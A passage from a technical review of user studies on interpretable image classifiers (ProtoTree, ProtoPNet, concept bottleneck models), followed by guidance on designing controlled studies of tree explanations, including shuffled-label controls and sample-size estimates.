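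People accepted 89.56% of ProtoTree's patches as showing a relevant part of the object, one of the best results among seven methods. But when they saw a patch next to the region it had matched in a new image, they accepted only 34.97% of the pairs as similar, compared with 42.98% for the best method. This confirms the earlier finding with a different study design and better outlines, so poor pictures can't be the whole explanation. The results also depend heavily on the question, because ProtoTree would have seemed easy to understand if people had been asked only about the patches.

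Davoodi and colleagues then asked people to predict each model's output from its ten most active prototypes, but left out ProtoTree because its structure didn't fit the test. For ProtoPNet, people were right 96.01% of the time, even though they had accepted only 40.41% of its matches. They could see a confidence score and a class number beside each prototype, so they could answer by finding the class with the highest scores. People can therefore predict a model's output accurately by comparing numbers, without understanding the concepts.

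### Deciding with named concepts

Recent studies have tested concept explanations more thoroughly, though not in the form of trees. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people in two studies. In one, 342 people sorted photographs of sparrows into two species with help from a concept bottleneck model. The model scored six concepts, such as "striped chest", and combined the scores in a weighted sum. Each person saw ten photographs, and the model was wrong on two of them.

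| Help from the model | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Predicted species only | 79% |
| Species and concepts | 82% |
| Species and concepts that people could change | 83% |

Only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw just the predicted species. Someone who copied the model every time would have scored 80%, so people using the model did barely better than the model alone.

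The benefit came mostly from photographs that the model classified correctly, where concepts raised people's accuracy from 74% to 90%. Judging from the rounded averages, on photographs the model got wrong, people were right roughly 70% of the time without help and only about half the time when they saw concepts they couldn't change. The drop wasn't significant, but it is consistent with *HIVE*, where explanations made wrong predictions convincing too.

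Letting people change the concepts seems to help. People changed a concept 33% of the time when the model had it wrong and 5% of the time when it had it right. They classified 88% of the photographs correctly when they made a change and 79% when they didn't. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Those who did were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the predicted species, though that may be because they were more motivated. In a tree, a correction would have an effect only if the concept lay on the image's path, so people might find correcting concepts less rewarding.

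In the other study, people sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate. Concepts did help them when the model was wrong, raising their accuracy from 55% with the predicted label alone to 68%. Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the kinds of help in either study. The sparrow photographs were easier than those in ordinary use because the researchers chose only images that clearly showed all six concepts.

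### Designing a sound study

To test whether a tree helps people, its builder can ask three groups to look for wrong predictions. One group sees only the predictions, one also sees the tree, and one sees the predictions with the same tree but its labels shuffled. The shuffled tree keeps its shape, branches, probabilities and predictions, but the node that tests for fur might now be labeled "wheel". If people do just as well with the shuffled tree as with the original, any help the tree gives doesn't come from its labels.

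*ProDG* (2026) used a related control, in which participants chose which of two explanations better matched an image. One was built from the classes the model ranked most likely and the other from random classes. This shows whether people can tell a real explanation from a random one, but not whether the real one helps them.

Class names would reveal which tree is shuffled, because a path from "fur" to "car" is obviously wrong. The builder can replace the names with numbers and show a few example photographs of each class. Labels that are wrong but plausible, such as "road" for "wheel", are also worth testing. If readers do equally well with either label, they aren't using the difference between them.

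Half of the predictions should be wrong, so that there are enough mistakes to measure how people handle them. The study should report results for right and wrong predictions separately. For example, the three groups might accept predictions at these rates.

| Group | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
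| Real tree | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Shuffled tree | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

If the real tree improves the difference by 20 points and a tree with shuffled labels improves it by 15, most of the benefit would come from the branch probabilities or the layout. Without the shuffled tree, the builder would have credited all 20 points to the concepts.

Separate rates also show how useful the tree would be in practice, where wrong predictions are rarer. If the network is right on 95% of images, readers of the real tree would catch half of the wrong predictions (2.5% of all images) but also reject a fifth of the right ones (19% of all images). They would raise nearly eight false alarms for every mistake they catch, which might be acceptable in a hospital but not in an app for naming birds.

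The report should state the chance level for each task, counting every possible answer. The chance level is 50% for accepting or rejecting these predictions. *DisParQ* gives it as 25% or lower for its survey, which offered four image regions and "none of the above".

Participants can still rate the explanation if the analysis combines their ratings with their answers. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts an explanation as misleading if a person finds it helpful but misjudges the prediction. In a study with 32 people, 3.1% of the responses for its concept-based method met this definition. The same count in the *NBDT* surveys would have shown how often people liked the tree's explanation of a wrong answer.

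For a surrogate tree, the builder should also have people predict the network's output, and should include images for which the tree and the network give different outputs. People who follow the tree will predict incorrectly on exactly those images, so leaving them out would hide the errors that low fidelity causes.

The number of participants depends on how much people differ from one another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

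n = 16 × (s / d)²

people, where s is the standard deviation of their scores. In the TreeICE study s was about 24 points, so detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 92 people per group, compared with the 35 it had. The scores for ProtoTree in the agreement task varied more, with a standard deviation of about 34 points, which would require about 185 people per group.
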